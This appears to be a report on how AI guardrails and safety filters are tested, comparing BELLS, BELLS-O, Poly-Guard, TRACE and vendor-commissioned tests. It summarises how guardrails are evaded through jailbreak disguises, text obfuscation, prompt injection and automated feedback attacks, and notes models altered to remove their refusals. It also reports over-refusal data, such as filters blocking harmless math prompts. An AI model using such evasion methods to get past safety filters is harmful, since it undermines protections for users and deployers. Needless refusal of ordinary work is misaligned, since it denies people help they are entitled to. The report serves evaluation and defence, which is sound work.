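The page on anti-abortion movements had passed in the regular rounds, although GPT-4.1 refused it three times out of four when asked repeatedly. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased. They couldn't measure the increase because they had no repeated runs from before it.

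The scoring rule mattered even more. GPT-4.1 often refused to repeat a page because it was too long, although it repeated many longer ones. The researchers shortened these pages and tried again, then counted any remaining refusals. Length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals but only 5.2% of GPT-5's. If those shares apply to the average rates, leaving out the length-based refusals would nearly eliminate the difference between the models, reducing GPT-4.1's rate to about 1.2% and GPT-5's to about 1.1%. The counts also exclude replies that seem to comply but change or omit text without saying so, which the researchers found increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5.

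A tester can check for drift by sending a small set of control prompts several times each at the start and end of a test, then again every few weeks. Abraham and Bucknall want vendors to disclose changes to filters and system prompts within a fixed period. A vendor may need to change a filter within hours when a new attack appears, so a disclosure deadline after the change would be more practical than advance notice.

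### When a model does the marking

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so testers often use a judge model to decide which ones are harmful. Suppose that the judge flags a share d of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones. If r is the true share of harmful answers, the measured share m will be

m = r × d + (1 − r) × f.

The MLCommons jailbreak judges flagged 83.6% of harmful answers, but they also wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. With such judges, a chatbot that gives harmful answers 5% of the time would appear to do so 40% of the time, and one that gives them 20% of the time would appear to do so 47% of the time. The scores would be similar even though the second chatbot gives harmful answers four times as often.

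If people label a random sample of the answers, the tester can estimate d and f and correct the result:

r = (m − f) ÷ (d − f).

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every chatbot. That may be false, since judge models are known to favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own. A tester comparing two products should therefore have people check a sample from each. NAAIMES also advises testers to keep the judge's own logs, so that others can find out whether a surprising score came from the chatbot or the judge.

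### Comparing chatbots without correct labels

Some languages and services have no labelled test. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) considered a Norwegian public agency that has to choose between chatbots. Their open-source tool, SimpleAudit, uses one language model to question a chatbot and another to judge the conversation. The judge grades each conversation from 0, a critical failure, to 4, and the tool converts the average to a score out of 100.

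Without correct labels, the researchers couldn't check whether the scores were right, so they tested whether the tool could detect a known difference. They compared Qwen chatbots of three sizes, each with an "abliterated" copy altered to remove its refusals. They ran every chatbot ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios. With the two larger local models as questioner and judge, the AUROC for telling normal runs from altered ones was between 0.89 and 1.00.

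They then checked what caused the scores to vary. A statistic called partial eta squared measures how much of the variation a factor explains once the other factors are accounted for. It was 0.52 for the chatbot under test, 0.28 for the questioner and 0.25 for the judge. The chatbot mattered most, but choosing a different questioner or judge could still change a score considerably.

Gautam and colleagues also examined how many runs a tester needs. For the normal chatbots, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, while an average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. They concluded that scores stabilise to within about one point after ten runs. This is too optimistic, because the nine runs were among the ten and were bound to have a similar average. If the runs are independent, the 8.3-point figure implies that a ten-run average is typically about 2.8 points from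 the score that unlimited runs would give, so a four-point gap between two chatbots on this test could easily be luck.

The choice of judge affected the ratings of serious failures most. The smallest judge gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 had rated as critical or high in severity. The two larger local judges did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 itself did so 4% of the time when it rated the conversations again. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5, not with people. GPT-5 was also so aggressive as a questioner that even the normal chatbots scored too low to tell apart.

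The Norwegian comparison used 36 scenarios. The largest Borealis model scored 43.7, six points above Google's Gemma 3 of the same size, and failed critically in 15.3% of cases, compared with 22.8% for Gemma. But Borealis had more critical failures on scenarios about language, so an agency that cared most about those might reasonably choose Gemma. Neither model scored well enough to suggest that it was safe to deploy.

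Removing a chatbot's refusals is a drastic change, so detecting it doesn't prove that SimpleAudit can rank two ordinary chatbots correctly. Gautam and colleagues did not compare the scores with human judgments, and they say that local experts must decide whether the scenarios reflect the real risks. They published the code, scenarios and raw results, so if a buyer or vendor chose a weak questioner to make a chatbot look safe, someone else could rerun the test with a stronger one and publish the difference.

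### What to publish and what to withhold

In February 2026 the NAAIMES members listed how much of a test to share as an unresolved question. Canada's AI safety institute proposed an answer that July in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation ministry, ISED. The institute recommended that evaluators be as open as possible by default and withhold only particular kinds of material. It said they should at least disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the system and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest.

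ISED distinguishes three audiences. For a guardrail test, its advice works out roughly like this:

| Audience | What it could receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The claim tested, versions, dates, settings, scoring rule, counts, error margins, who paid, and a description of the prompts |
| Trusted bodies, such as government institutes | Dangerous prompts, hidden test sets and successful attack methods, under security controls |
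| The vendor | Detailed findings about weaknesses, so that it can fix them |

ISED's exceptions cover much of what a guardrail test contains. ISED wants evaluators to keep anything that could help an attacker out of public reports, and says that contamination will fall substantially only if they withhold a large part of the test set. Even a tester who follows the policy of maximum openness may therefore publish too little for others to rerun the test. Some testers compromise, as *BELLS-O* does by releasing its data to approved applicants.

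Testers can still publish each prompt's result under an ID number without publishing the prompt. Readers could then check the arithmetic, compare two guardrails with McNemar's test and see whether failures cluster in one category. Testers should also say how much material they withheld and why, since a vendor with the right to redact a report could hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. If testers also withhold some failed prompts from the vendor, they can later use them to check whether the vendor fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the examples it saw.

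### Checking a result without seeing everything

A second tester who is given all the material can check a partly secret test by labelling a random sample of the answers, recalculating the scores and sending the prompts again. Readers then have to trust that the second tester is competent and has no stake in the result. Government bodies are obvious candidates. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST, the American standards agency, has started testing models on data that their developers have not seen, beginning with models that interpret images as well as text.

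Secure hardware, such as the enclave that Google DeepMind and its partners tried, can produce a signed record of which program ran, so readers don't have to trust the tester as much. They must still trust the maker of the hardware and the people who inspected the program. They also need evidence that the files in the enclave match those in the public service. Abraham and Bucknall found one host, Replicate, that identifies each model version by a hash of its contents, which shows that vendors could provide part of this evidence.

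Neither method shows how well a guardrail handles real users' messages, which privacy rules may forbid anyone to read. In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) propose using another model to predict whether each of the guardrail's verdicts is right. This model learns from labelled public examples, then reads the private messages so that no person has to. For stricter privacy rules, the researchers also tried a version that receives only a "fingerprint", a deliberately blurred numerical summary of each message.

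They tested the idea on 13 public datasets, treating each in turn as if it were private. Someone who simply assumed that every verdict was right would be correct as often as the guardrail itself, so the predictions are useful only if they beat the guardrail's accuracy:

| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | Accuracy of predictions from the text (GPT-5.4) | Accuracy of predictions from fingerprints |
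|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 82–84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 76–79% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 81–83% | 72% |

Reading the text helped considerably on average, but for Qwen3Guard it beat the simple assumption in only six to eight of the 13 datasets. The fingerprints protected privacy better but added little, and predictions based on them caught only 14–29% of the guardrails' mistakes. Faulkner and colleagues warn that systematic errors in the predictions would bias any estimate of a guardrail's overall accuracy. An outsider would also have to trust the company running the service to include all its traffic and report the result honestly, because only the company has the messages.

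## What open tests of guardrails have found

A deployer who needs a filter can buy a purpose-built one or ask a general language model whether each prompt is harmful. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French non-profit, has compared these options twice with outside collaborators. The general models performed better in the 2025 comparison, but in 2026 the better option depended on the task.

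### BELLS, 2025

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes the 2025 benchmark BELLS. It started with 990 prompts, a third of them harmless, a third borderline and a third harmful. The researchers made more than 5,000 others by disguising these with known jailbreak methods. In January and February 2025 they tested five guardrails on the market: Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, Protect AI's LLM Guard, WhyLabs' LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard. They also tested six general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by giving them a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for benign ones.

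Each system received a score between 0 and 1:

score = ¼ × detection rate on direct requests + ¼ × detection rate on disguised requests + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate).

All six general models outscored all five guardrails. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. The best guardrail, NeMo, scored 0.820 and ran on an older general model, GPT-3.5, with more elaborate instructions. The weakest general model, Mistral Large, beat NeMo by only 0.005, far less than the margin of error.

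The main results table seems to have two columns the wrong way round. It shows Lakera catching 77.8% of direct requests and 66.5% of disguised ones. But another table breaks down Lakera's results on direct requests into eleven kinds of harm, and those rates average 66.5%. The discrepancy is larger for LLM Guard. The main table credits it with 79.9% of direct requests, while its rates in the breakdown average 0.6%. The formula gives both columns equal weight, so swapping them back leaves the scores and the ranking as they were. These are some of the results with the columns corrected:

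| System | Direct harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught most of the disguised requests and almost none of the plain ones, so they were probably reacting to the form of an attack rather than its subject. Both products specialise in detecting attacks, but the researchers defend testing them on plain requests because a real service receives both kinds. A deployer could still pair such a detector with a separate content filter, an option that a single score doesn't reflect. The score also overrates filters that rarely flag anything. A filter that never flagged anything would get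 0.5, which accounts for most of LLM Guard's 0.700.

The paper acknowledges that GPT-4 may have had a slight advantage because the researchers used it to label the prompts before people reviewed the borderline and harmful ones. That advantage can't explain why the other general models also did well.

The general models were better at recognising harmful requests than at refusing them. Mistral Large answered more than half of the requests it had itself classified as harmful, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30%. A deployer could therefore block some harmful requests by having the same model classify each prompt before answering it.

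### BELLS-O, 2026

Waibl and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, supported by a grant from the AI Security Institute, replaced the single score with separate results for each task. The content moderation tests used 1,100 plainly harmful and 300 plainly harmless prompts, and a similar set of chatbot answers. The jailbreak detection tests used about 19,000 prompts from four collections. The last task was detecting prompt injection, in which someone plants text to override a model's instructions. The researchers ran the content moderation tests five times and the others once.

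| System | Type | Direct requests: caught / false positives | Disguised requests: caught / false positives | Seconds per direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Specialised | 94.9% / 0.0% | Not tested | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% / 0.3% | 88.2% / 14.7% | 0.72 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% / 20.3% | 95.3% / 81.9% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% / 0.3% | 90.5% / 15.9% | 1.04 |
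| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 74.0% / 0.0% | 77.7% / 14.4% | Not timed |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% / 2.0% | Not tested | 0.29 |
| PIGuard | Specialised | Not tested | 72.7% / 58.5% | Not tested |

On direct requests, the best specialised filters and general models caught 93–95%, and the gap between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b could be due to chance. On chatbot answers, the best systems caught 94–96%. The median detection rate on direct requests was 89.0% for the 15 specialised filters and 89.5% for the nine general models. But the specialised filters ranged from 18.3% to 94.9%, so a buyer can infer little about a product's quality from the fact that it is specialised.

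The specialised filters were about five times faster at the median. Part of this advantage is because the researchers ran many of them on rented machines and left network delay out of those timings. Among systems reached over the internet, the specialised ones were about three times faster.

Cost depends mainly on how a deployer runs the filter. Checking 1,000 prompts one at a time cost $0.129 with Qwen3Guard and $0.064 with gpt-oss-120b. Processing the prompts in large batches cut Qwen3Guard's cost to $0.004. A busy service could get close to that figure, but a small one would pay for a machine that is often idle.

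General models did better than specialised detectors on disguised requests. They had the higher median detection rate on three of the four collections, and a median false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for the specialised detectors. The specialised detectors caught more in the fourth collection, which consists of jailbreak prompts gathered from the internet. Those prompts have been public for years, so the detectors' developers may have trained on them. The collection also has no harmless prompts, so it can't be used to measure false positives.

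The false positives include innocent requests that Waibl and colleagues disguised as jailbreaks. The researchers count flagging these as a mistake because they judge a request by its intent. A bank might reasonably want to block every disguised request, since few of its customers would have an innocent reason to send one. For that bank, Lakera's 81.9% false positive rate on disguised requests would be much less of a problem than its 20.3% rate on ordinary prompts.

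Two specialised detectors did best at detecting prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% with 0.3% false positives, and Lakera caught 95.6% with 14.4% false positives. The best general model caught 69.2%. But the researchers had asked the general models whether each text was harmful, and many of the planted instructions were fairly innocuous. Asking about injection might have narrowed the gap, most of which came from one of the two collections. On the other, GPT-5.2 caught 96.0%, close to PIGuard's 99.0%.

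### How the set-up affected the scores

Each general model received the same short instruction, which suited some better than others. In separate trials on direct requests, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. A deployer who tried a few instructions could therefore get a different ranking.

How a study handles missing verdicts also affects its results. The small model gpt-oss-20b failed to give a usable verdict on 19.7% of direct prompts, and Waibl and colleagues left these cases out of the model's rates. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes stopped Claude before it could reply, and the researchers counted these stops as flags. Excluding them would have lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate on disguised requests from 14.4% to 3.5%.

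The researchers also had to correct their own prompts, some of which an uncensored Mistral model had written. In an early run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, suspiciously far ahead of the other systems. After the researchers had another model paraphrase the Mistral-written prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. A similar problem may remain with Claude Haiku 4.5, which helped select the machine-written prompts and caught 77.4% of them but only 57.8% of the others.

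### Why the verdict changed

The results of the two tests may differ partly because of which guardrails were included. The 2025 researchers chose their five guardrails partly because an earlier benchmark had not covered them, and they left out well-known guard models such as IBM's Granite Guardian. If they had included the stronger guard models, the general models might not have won so clearly. Specialised filters may also have improved in the year between the tests. Qwen3Guard, for example, did not exist in early 2025. But improvement may not be the whole explanation, because WildGuard, a guard model from 2024, caught 92.5% of the direct requests in BELLS-O.

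Other evidence from 2025 supports this. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails, including one that ran on GPT-4o. IBM's small Granite Guardian 3B had a higher F1 score than the GPT-4o guardrail on nine of twelve sets of texts and a lower score on the other three, which came from social media.

The tasks also changed. BELLS tested attack detectors on plain requests and averaged the results, while BELLS-O tested most specialised systems only on the job they were made for. Lakera Guard is the only specialised product with BELLS-O results for both direct and disguised requests, so the 2025 formula can be applied to its 2026 figures. It would score about 0.86, and GPT-5.2, a general model, would still score higher, at about 0.95.

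The 2025 finding about jailbreaks still held after counting false alarms on disguised harmless requests, which the BELLS score ignored. Including them made the specialised jailbreak detectors look worse. The finding about ordinary content moderation did not hold when speed counted too, because speed favoured the specialised filters.

### What a deployer can decide from the results

The published results are detailed enough for deployers to choose products that suit their needs. A busy forum that mostly needs to catch openly harmful posts could start with Qwen3Guard. A service that reads documents from strangers could add PIGuard. A deployer who expects jailbreaks and can tolerate a second's delay might prefer GPT-5.2, or GPT-5.4, which missed more attacks but had fewer false positives. Of six pairs of related models, the newer or larger one had fewer false positives in five, but a clearly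 higher detection rate in only one or two.

Overall rates can hide a weakness that matters to a particular service, so a mental health charity that looked only at them could easily choose the wrong guardrail. GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% of direct requests overall but only 66.6% of those about self-harm. Qwen3Guard caught 91.0% of the self-harm requests and gpt-oss-120b caught 93.4%. Each category had 100 harmful prompts, so the margin of error is up to about 9 points, which is too small to explain GPT-5.2's result.

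All 24 systems caught a smaller share of the 300 harmful prompts that the researchers wrote by hand than of the 420 they took from existing collections. This may be partly because the systems had seen the public prompts in training, but the handwritten ones may also have been harder. Qwen3Guard-8B still caught 91.0% of the handwritten prompts, so its sharp drop on Young's new prompts was probably due largely to how subtle those were.

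The false-positive rates call for more caution because the test used only 300 harmless prompts, so a result of 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline prompts, which probably cause most false alarms in practice. They counted Qwen3Guard's separate label for controversial texts as a flag. If they had not, the model would have caught 82.3% of direct requests instead of 94.9%. A deployer would need borderline prompts from its own service to decide whether to count this label as a flag.

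Most scores were stable over time. On direct requests, 17 of 22 systems stayed within two points of their detection rates from about six months earlier. Many of the larger changes came from the test software. ThinkGuard, for example, gained nine points because the researchers had changed how they read its answers. But Lakera's false-positive rate rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because the vendor had updated the product.

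### Comparison with Poly-Guard and TRACE

Two other open benchmarks tested many of the same products. For Poly-Guard, Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 real policies, such as social networks' rules and financial guidance. They had language models write texts that broke these policies, then changed each text slightly to make a matching harmless version. For TRACE, Wu and colleagues tested 18 downloadable guard models, but no commercial services or general models.

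The table compares prompt detection in BELLS-O with F1 scores from the other two benchmarks. Poly-Guard's scores vary widely by subject, so the table gives the lowest and highest.

| Guardrail | BELLS-O: caught / false positives | Poly-Guard: F1 by subject | TRACE: F1 on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 94.9% / 0.0% | Not tested | 88.4 |
| WildGuard | 92.5% / 0.3% | 55.0–86.5 | 86.4 |
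| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% / 2.3% | 0.3–59.1 | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% / 2.0% | 5.3–83.5 | 66.5 |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 52.9% / 1.7% | 0.0–20.7 | Not tested |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% / 0.0% | 0.0–26.8 | 49.4 |

The three benchmarks ranked the guardrails in a broadly similar order. WildGuard did well in all three, Llama Guard 4 was usually well behind it, and ShieldGemma 2B was near the bottom. The benchmarks used different prompts and were run by mostly different researchers, so their agreement is better evidence than any one ranking.

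The commercial services did much worse in Poly-Guard. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail outscored Microsoft's and OpenAI's services on all twelve sets of texts, with F1 scores between 28.3 and 80.2. The detailed results from BELLS-O suggest why the services did worse. In a single run of that test, Microsoft's service caught about 90% of prompts involving hate speech, sexual content, self-harm and harm to minors, but only 13% of those about violating privacy and 7% of those about hacking. Poly-Guard covers subjects such as finance, law and workplace conduct, where those strengths are of little use, and Microsoft's service caught none of its harmful finance texts. A deployer should therefore check what a service is meant to detect before comparing its overall score.

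In BELLS-O, ShieldGemma missed more than four-fifths of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, but in TRACE it wrongly flagged large amounts of safe text. The same model can't flag both too little and too much on similar prompts at the same settings, so the two tests probably used different settings. In BELLS-O, changing the temperature alone lowered the model's detection rate by 6.5 points.

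The benchmarks also give conflicting results on model size. Kang and colleagues found that the smaller version of LlamaGuard 3 had a higher average F1 score than the larger one, and concluded that larger guard models are not always better. But half of their texts were harmful, and the smaller model's results imply a precision of about 50%, the same as random flagging. On social media messages, the larger model missed many harmful texts, which lowered its F1 score, but its precision was about 80%, better than random flagging. In TRACE, the larger model scored 73.1 on prompts and the smaller one scored 48.4.

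Unlike the other benchmarks, TRACE also tests guard models on the reasoning that some chatbots write out before they answer. This text can contain dangerous details even if the final answer is a refusal. The 18 guard models had an average F1 score of 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on final answers and 66.3 on reasoning. WildGuard scored 86.4 on prompts but only 59.6 on reasoning. A deployer that shows users a chatbot's reasoning can't assume that a good prompt filter will also work on that reasoning.

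### What the open tests leave out

Most of these results concern single pieces of text. BELLS-O doesn't include attacks spread over several messages, AI agents that take actions, or real users' traffic, and its content moderation prompts are almost all in English. Poly-Guard includes conversations. Of the 14 guardrails that Kang and colleagues compared this way, 12 did better on conversations than on single texts when the subject was programming, and 13 did when it was cybersecurity. But the conversations were fixed in advance, so they don't show what happens when a user changes tactics after each refusal.

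The benchmarks contain some evidence that guardrails do much worse against stronger attackers. Kang and colleagues took harmful texts that their five strongest guardrails had all caught, then altered them with automated methods that use feedback to improve an attack. IBM's Granite Guardian 5B missed 92.8% of the altered texts, three others missed between 64.5% and 77.6%, and WildGuard missed 19.8%. Before the attacks, Granite had matched or beaten WildGuard on many subjects, so a deployer choosing by those scores could have picked the guardrail that was much easier to evade.

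Guardrails also missed many harmful requests that were disguised in fixed ways. In BELLS-O, 17 of 19 systems caught less than half of the harmful requests that used one kind of text obfuscation. Obfuscated text was also the worst category in TRACE, where PolyGuard-8B, the best model on prompts overall, had an F1 score of 4.6 on this category. ShieldGemma scored 47.3, but it may have flagged everything, which would explain why its two sizes had identical scores on prompts, reasoning and answers. None of the benchmarks measured how many hours a skilled person would need to find a way past each guardrail.

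Open tests almost entirely omit the filters that the largest AI companies build for their own chatbots. Waibl and colleagues could not include Anthropic's constitutional classifiers because Anthropic doesn't offer them as a separate product. They did observe some of Anthropic's filtering by accident when they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a guardrail. Anthropic's classifiers stopped 3,968 of about 21,300 jailbreak and injection prompts, including 266 harmless ones. The researchers could not see the classifiers' scores or thresholds, or test the classifiers separately from Claude.

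The products also change faster than the benchmarks. xAI had retired Grok 4.1 Fast before Waibl and colleagues could include it in their repeated runs, and Anthropic has since deprecated Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newest general model they tested, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. Other researchers could run the benchmark on newer models without waiting for CeSIA to test them.

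## Reading tests that vendors run or pay for

When the open tests leave out a product or filter, the only available figures often come from the vendor or a laboratory it hired. These figures may be accurate, but to judge them a reader needs to know who wrote the pass criteria, picked the test material, granted access, paid for the work and decided what to publish.

### F5's score of 98.36%

F5 is an American company whose products run and protect other companies' web applications. Its product F5 AI Guardrails checks the traffic between a business's users and its AI models. In March 2026, F5 (2026) announced that SecureIQLab, a security testing laboratory in Texas, had tested the product with 19,679 adversarial payloads, or inputs designed to cause harm. The product blocked 19,356 of them (98.36%).

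It therefore missed 323. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, for an interval of 98.2% to 98.5%. This interval is very narrow, but it covers only the chance variation from sampling payloads of the same kind. It also assumes that the payloads were independent. If the laboratory had made them all by varying 500 basic attacks, and all variants of each attack passed or failed together, the margin would be about 1.1 points.

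A second test by the same laboratory suggests that the choice of payloads affects the result much more than the margin of error does. SecureIQLab tested the guardrail together with F5's web firewall, using about 2,000 attacks and harmless payloads. The combination blocked 95% of prompt injections, whereas the guardrail alone had blocked 99.33% in the larger test. The miss rate was about seven times as high, although adding a firewall should not make a guardrail miss more attacks. F5's announcement doesn't give the number of prompt injections in either test, so some of the difference could be chance.

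The larger test had ten categories of attack. F5's announcement gives scores for five of them, all above the overall score, so the other five must have lowered it. F5's product page gives one of the missing scores, 95.7% on unsafe outputs. If the categories were equally large, the remaining four would average about 97.9%. But a small category could hide a serious weakness, since the guardrail could miss every payload in a category of 100 and lose only half a point overall. F5 mentions model extraction, in which an attacker tries to copy a model, among the threats tested, but neither page gives a score for it.

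Neither page gives a false-positive rate for the guardrail. That rate matters because a product that blocked everything would score 100% on adversarial payloads. F5 reports "93.4% false positive avoidance" for the second test, but this figure describes the web firewall and implies that the firewall wrongly blocked 6.6% of harmless requests. *Beyond Benchmarks*, by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, uses the F5 test as its worked example and lists false-positive rates among the things buyers should require.

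F5 offers the full report for download. These are the questions a buyer should take to it:

| Decision | What F5's public pages disclose | What a buyer still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | SecureIQLab designed the test without F5's involvement | What counted as a block |
| Material | 19,679 payloads in ten categories | Where they came from, how many basic attacks they represent, whether testers adapted them, and how the guardrail treated harmless requests |
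| Access | SecureIQLab ran the test without F5's involvement | Which version and settings it tested, and whether customers get the same ones |
| Payment | F5 "engaged" the laboratory | What F5 paid for, and whether it will hire the laboratory again |
| Publication | F5 promotes the result and distributes the report | Whether F5 could have kept a bad result private |

F5 calls the test "100% Independent & Objective". F5 says the laboratory controlled the criteria and the staff, but the word "engaged" suggests that F5 paid. If F5 could also withhold a bad result, that would matter more than the payment. If ten vendors each commission a test and publish only scores above 95%, readers won't see any of the lower scores, however bad they are.

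### The same laboratory without a sponsor

SecureIQLab has also planned a self-funded comparison. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) follows a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body that grew out of antivirus testing. The laboratory published the plan before testing began and named 18 products it was considering, including one from F5.

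The plan answers several of the questions in the table. The laboratory uses each vendor's recommended default settings and discloses any exceptions. Eight of the 32 scenarios are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as security training that mentions prompt injection, or order numbers that look like passwords. Automated scripts run many of the attacks, and human red-teamers try others. However, anyone who wants the details of a scenario has to ask the laboratory.

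This comparison will give a product 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without a useful log, and 25% for logging it without blocking it. A product that logged every attack but blocked none would therefore score 25%. Because these scores are not detection rates, readers can't compare them with F5's 98.36%, which is the share of payloads blocked.

Vendors see their results before publication and have two weeks to dispute them, but the laboratory makes the final decision. Until the dispute period ends, vendors can also ask to withdraw, even after seeing their scores. The laboratory accepts only three reasons for withdrawal, one of which is that publication would not serve the public interest. If it lets a vendor withdraw after testing, the results list the product as "Tested, not published", so readers know that a score exists.

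SecureIQLab sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing. A vendor with a poor score is unlikely to buy that right, so the laboratory has some interest in good scores even when no vendor pays for the test. Even so, SecureIQLab (2026) reported security scores from 36.3% to 98.5% in a comparison of 12 cloud firewalls. Buyers can see from that range that the best firewall did unusually well on the test. F5's 98.36% has no competitors' scores to compare it with, so buyers can't tell whether other vendors' products would have scored 80% or 99% on the same payloads.

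### Vendors who help write the questions

In March 2026, another testing company, NSS Labs, published two white papers on how to choose AI security products. Two NSS Labs employees wrote them, with contributions from two people at F5, two at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and one at Microsoft. All three companies sell guardrails, so their employees helped advise buyers on how to judge products their employers sell.

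NSS Labs' *Evaluating enterprise AI security* offers much good advice. It recommends that vendors disclose their test methods, the limits of what they tested and the false positives that come with their detection rates. It advises buyers to negotiate the right to attack the product themselves from time to time, ask for figures from real use over a meaningful period, and treat a vendor's restrictions on customer testing as a warning sign.

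F5 hosts a copy of the paper on its website and has inserted advertisements for its SecureIQLab result between the sections. The advertisements mention 20,000 attacks but no false-positive rate, so they don't fully follow the advice that F5 staff helped write.

F5's *Setting the standard* (2026) defends the vendors' involvement. It argues that the industry has no widely accepted way to test guardrails, and that F5, AWS and Microsoft see attacks and failures in large companies that most other vendors never encounter. This is plausible, and a paper written without such experience might have missed important problems. But the contributors could also influence which features buyers consider essential. NSS Labs' *AI security beyond the model* concludes that a model's own safety training is not enough and that businesses need guardrails outside the model, which the contributors' employers sell.

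The conflict of interest matters less here than it would in a product test, because the papers don't rank products and readers can judge each recommendation on its merits without access to any data.

The test method that NSS Labs (2026) released in April has eight parts, including prompt injection, data leaks and the behaviour of AI agents. Vendors don't see all the test cases in advance, but the laboratory tests each product only on the features that its vendor has publicly documented. This is fair to specialised products, which BELLS marked down for missing attacks they were not designed to catch. It also lets a vendor avoid a test by leaving a feature out of its documentation. A product with two documented features could pass every test it was given while one with eight failed a few, so buyers need to know which tests the laboratory skipped before they compare results.

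### Vendors that rank products

Some vendors publish comparisons that include their own products. In February 2025, the guardrail vendor Guardrails AI released the *AI Guardrails Index*, which covers six tasks, including detecting jailbreaks and keeping a chatbot from discussing competitors. The company's own products lead most of the tasks on the index's summary page.

Some of the leads vendors report are tiny. For jailbreaks, Guardrails AI gives its own detector a score of 0.8118 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku 0.8101. In a 693-sample test for made-up statements, it scores its own product at 0.766 and its nearest competitor, MiniCheck, at 0.752. If these scores can be treated as ordinary percentages, the margin of error on each is about 3 points, twice the lead. Guardrails AI's product also took about six times as long as MiniCheck.

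The choice of tasks probably helped the publisher too. The index compares the company's purpose-built product for spotting mentions of competitors with a general Google service for analysing entities in text. A deployer that doesn't need this feature can ignore the result, but it still adds to the impression that one company makes the best guardrails.

There are also signs of careless editing. The leaderboard gives Claude's response time as 1.8 milliseconds, which is far too fast for a large language model reached over the internet. The summary chart uses seconds, so the leaderboard may have the wrong unit. The conclusion on made-up statements also calls MiniCheck a Guardrails AI product, although the leaderboard credits it to Bespoke Labs.

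Readers can find such mistakes because the index is fairly open. Guardrails AI says in *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* that it has released the data and code so that others can reproduce the results. A competitor could rerun the test, add its own product or show that a different mix of tasks produces a different winner. Outsiders can check much less of F5's test, even though a separate laboratory ran it.

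A vendor can also advertise a result from a benchmark it didn't design. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, which researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built. This avoids the problem of a vendor designing its own test, although IBM still chose which result to publicise. Of GuardBench's 40 datasets, 35 already existed, so guard models may have trained on some of them. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B came third on GuardBench, but in Young's study it caught only half of the harmful prompts.

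### A security company tests the cloud platforms

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tested the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms in early 2025. It comes from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells guardrails that businesses can add to the ones their cloud provider supplies. Unit 42 used the same underlying model on each platform, turned on every safety filter and chose the strictest settings. The test had 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 harmful ones from JailbreakBench.

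| Platform | Harmful prompts blocked by the input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

This test is more useful than many vendor figures because it reports both how often each platform caught attacks and how often it blocked harmless prompts. Platforms 2 and 3 caught almost the same number of attacks, but Platform 3 blocked more than 20 times as many harmless prompts. Mathematics questions made up 95 of its 131 false positives. A customer would probably not keep the strictest setting if it blocked that many harmless prompts, so the test doesn't show how Platform 3 performs in normal use.

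Unit 42 withheld the platforms' names to avoid bias. This prevents a security company from using the study to attack a particular competitor, but buyers can't use the results to choose a platform, and the platforms' owners can't correct mistakes. The study has at least one inconsistency. Platform 1 blocked 65 of the 123 harmful prompts, which leaves 58 misses, but a later table breaks down only 51.

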